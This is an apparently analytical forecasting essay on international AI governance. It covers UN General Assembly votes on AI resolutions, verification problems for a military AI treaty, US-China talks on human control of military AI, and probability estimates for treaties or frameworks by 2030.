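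The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment. Ireland also accused the sponsors of trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions there had begun. Britain said the vote itself showed a lack of consensus. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

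Most of these reasons for voting no had little to do with AI. European governments had accepted the panel and the dialogue in 2025, so their opposition is poor evidence of what they would accept from another sponsor. The space resolutions had already lost support after the invasion of Ukraine because Russia sponsored them, and this one probably lost support for the same reason. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, accused Western governments of trying to postpone decisions on sharing technology.

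The low number of yes votes is more surprising. Russia's resolutions on space still receive about 120 yes votes, mostly from developing countries, but this draft, addressed to those same countries, received only 79. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next global dialogue. Mexico voted yes but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Many developing countries evidently want a say in how AI is governed without choosing between Russia and the West. The draft goes to the plenary in December, but it would not start negotiations even if adopted.

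The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a binding treaty on AI in May 2024, two months after the Assembly's first AI resolution. Like the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the treaty was made outside the Assembly. It requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it does not cover national defence. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it the day it opened for signature. Russia and China have not joined.

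### How AI differs from earlier weapons

Companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI systems, so those two governments could restrain most of the leading developers, just as two governments could keep bombs out of orbit in 1963. An agreement between two countries is easier to negotiate than one among many, but each side still needs a reason to want it. Neither superpower had much use for orbiting bombs, whereas both the United States and China want the best AI. Klare's 2025 article connects the American no votes with Trump's talk of a race for "global dominance" in the technology.

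AI is also mainly a civilian technology, which makes a treaty harder but not impossible. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers substances that factories use in plastics and pesticides, and its members accept inspections of civilian plants. Reaching that agreement took more than twenty years.

Governments depend more on private companies for AI than they did for rockets or landmines. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), said in October 2026 that companies' design decisions determine whether military AI is reliable and can operate lawfully (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). UNIDIR is writing voluntary guidelines for these companies. An Assembly vote does not predict what the companies will do, although a state that joined a treaty could regulate those on its territory.

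AI is also much easier to copy than a nuclear weapon, which needs fissile material that is hard to make. Training a leading AI model requires large numbers of advanced chips, which inspectors could in principle count. But anyone who obtains the trained model's file can copy it and run it on far fewer chips. An agreement on training could therefore begin with a few states, while one on military use would need dozens, and the number of states capable of such use would keep growing.

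Counting the chips in a data centre would not show what they were being used for. Checking a nuclear command system would be even harder, because inspectors would need access to some of a government's most secret networks. Geiss said that AI is entering so many areas, including early warning and reconnaissance, that it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control". Negotiators would have to define that point before anyone could check whether a state had passed it.

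States can still adopt a treaty that they can't verify. The Biological Weapons Convention covers a mostly civilian science and has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran a large germ weapons programme. The leading states could all join a similar AI treaty, but it could restrain few of them.

The seventeen earlier proposals give a rough estimate for the two military subjects. The resolutions on military AI and nuclear command contain no negotiating mandate, and at least one of the six powers voted against each of them. Using the same small-sample correction as before, the likelihood ratios for these two features are:

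no mandate: 0.64 / 0.90 = 0.71

an opponent among the six powers: 0.33 / 0.60 = 0.56

A forecaster who started with a 10 percent chance of a treaty, or odds of 1 to 9, would then calculate:

(1 / 9) × 0.71 × 0.56 = 0.044, or about 4 percent

This calculation treats the two features as independent, which they probably are not. Its starting figure is also too high, because all seventeen earlier proposals at least included a call for a treaty. The chance of a global treaty on either subject by the end of 2030 is probably closer to 1 or 2 percent.

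### The talks between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control".

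The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

These talks are better evidence than the Assembly votes of what the two governments might accept, because an agreement would restrain both of them. They also fit the US position at the UN, which was to reject a UN role but welcome discussions elsewhere. A forecaster who read the American no votes as a refusal to discuss limits on AI would not have expected the autumn talks.

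Still, the November 2026 understanding is much vaguer than the 1963 one. Before the Assembly voted, both superpowers had publicly supported keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit, and it was clear which weapons they meant. In 2026 the two governments described their understanding in different words, and only the American account mentioned military decisions. "Human control" could mean that a person approves every strike or only that a person can switch the system off.

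The incident channel resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a war, but it does not limit weapons. The 1963 sequence is a mildly encouraging precedent for a treaty, though later crises led to other hotlines without treaties.

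Funding is another sign of interest, though a weak one. Geiss told reporters that all five NPT-recognised nuclear powers have helped fund a centre on AI and security that UNIDIR opened in the summer of 2026. None of the five had voted for the nuclear command resolution, so they were evidently willing to fund research on the problem without supporting the Assembly's response to it.

The United States and China have perhaps an even chance of issuing a written joint statement by the end of 2030 on human control of nuclear weapons or other military decisions. Biden and Xi already agreed on the nuclear part, and a statement doesn't need approval from Congress. A binding treaty has about a 3 percent chance, because two-thirds of the US Senate would have to approve it and the two governments would first have to agree on what counts as human control. If both governments published the same sentence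 on human control and named the systems it covered, these estimates should rise considerably, even without a UN vote.

### The Secretary-General's deadline

On 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The Secretary-General cannot start negotiations, and his earlier deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons is about to pass without one. His term ends on 31 December, so a successor will have to take up the proposal. In the week of his appeal, the Second Committee could not agree on a draft that mostly restated the UN's existing role.

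Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 delegations spoke about AI in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. More delegations mentioned AI than climate change or human rights. That makes further AI resolutions very likely, but attention alone has not produced an agreement on nuclear disarmament, which governments have discussed since 1946.

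A framework does not have to be binding, so Guterres's goal is easier to reach than a treaty. States could agree on one at the next global dialogue in 2027, and there is perhaps a 20 percent chance that the Assembly will adopt a document with that name by the end of that year. The United States would almost certainly oppose a framework whose oversight body could inspect companies or data centres. If the body could only publish reports, the United States might still vote no, as it did on the scientific panel, but the document would probably pass with a large majority.
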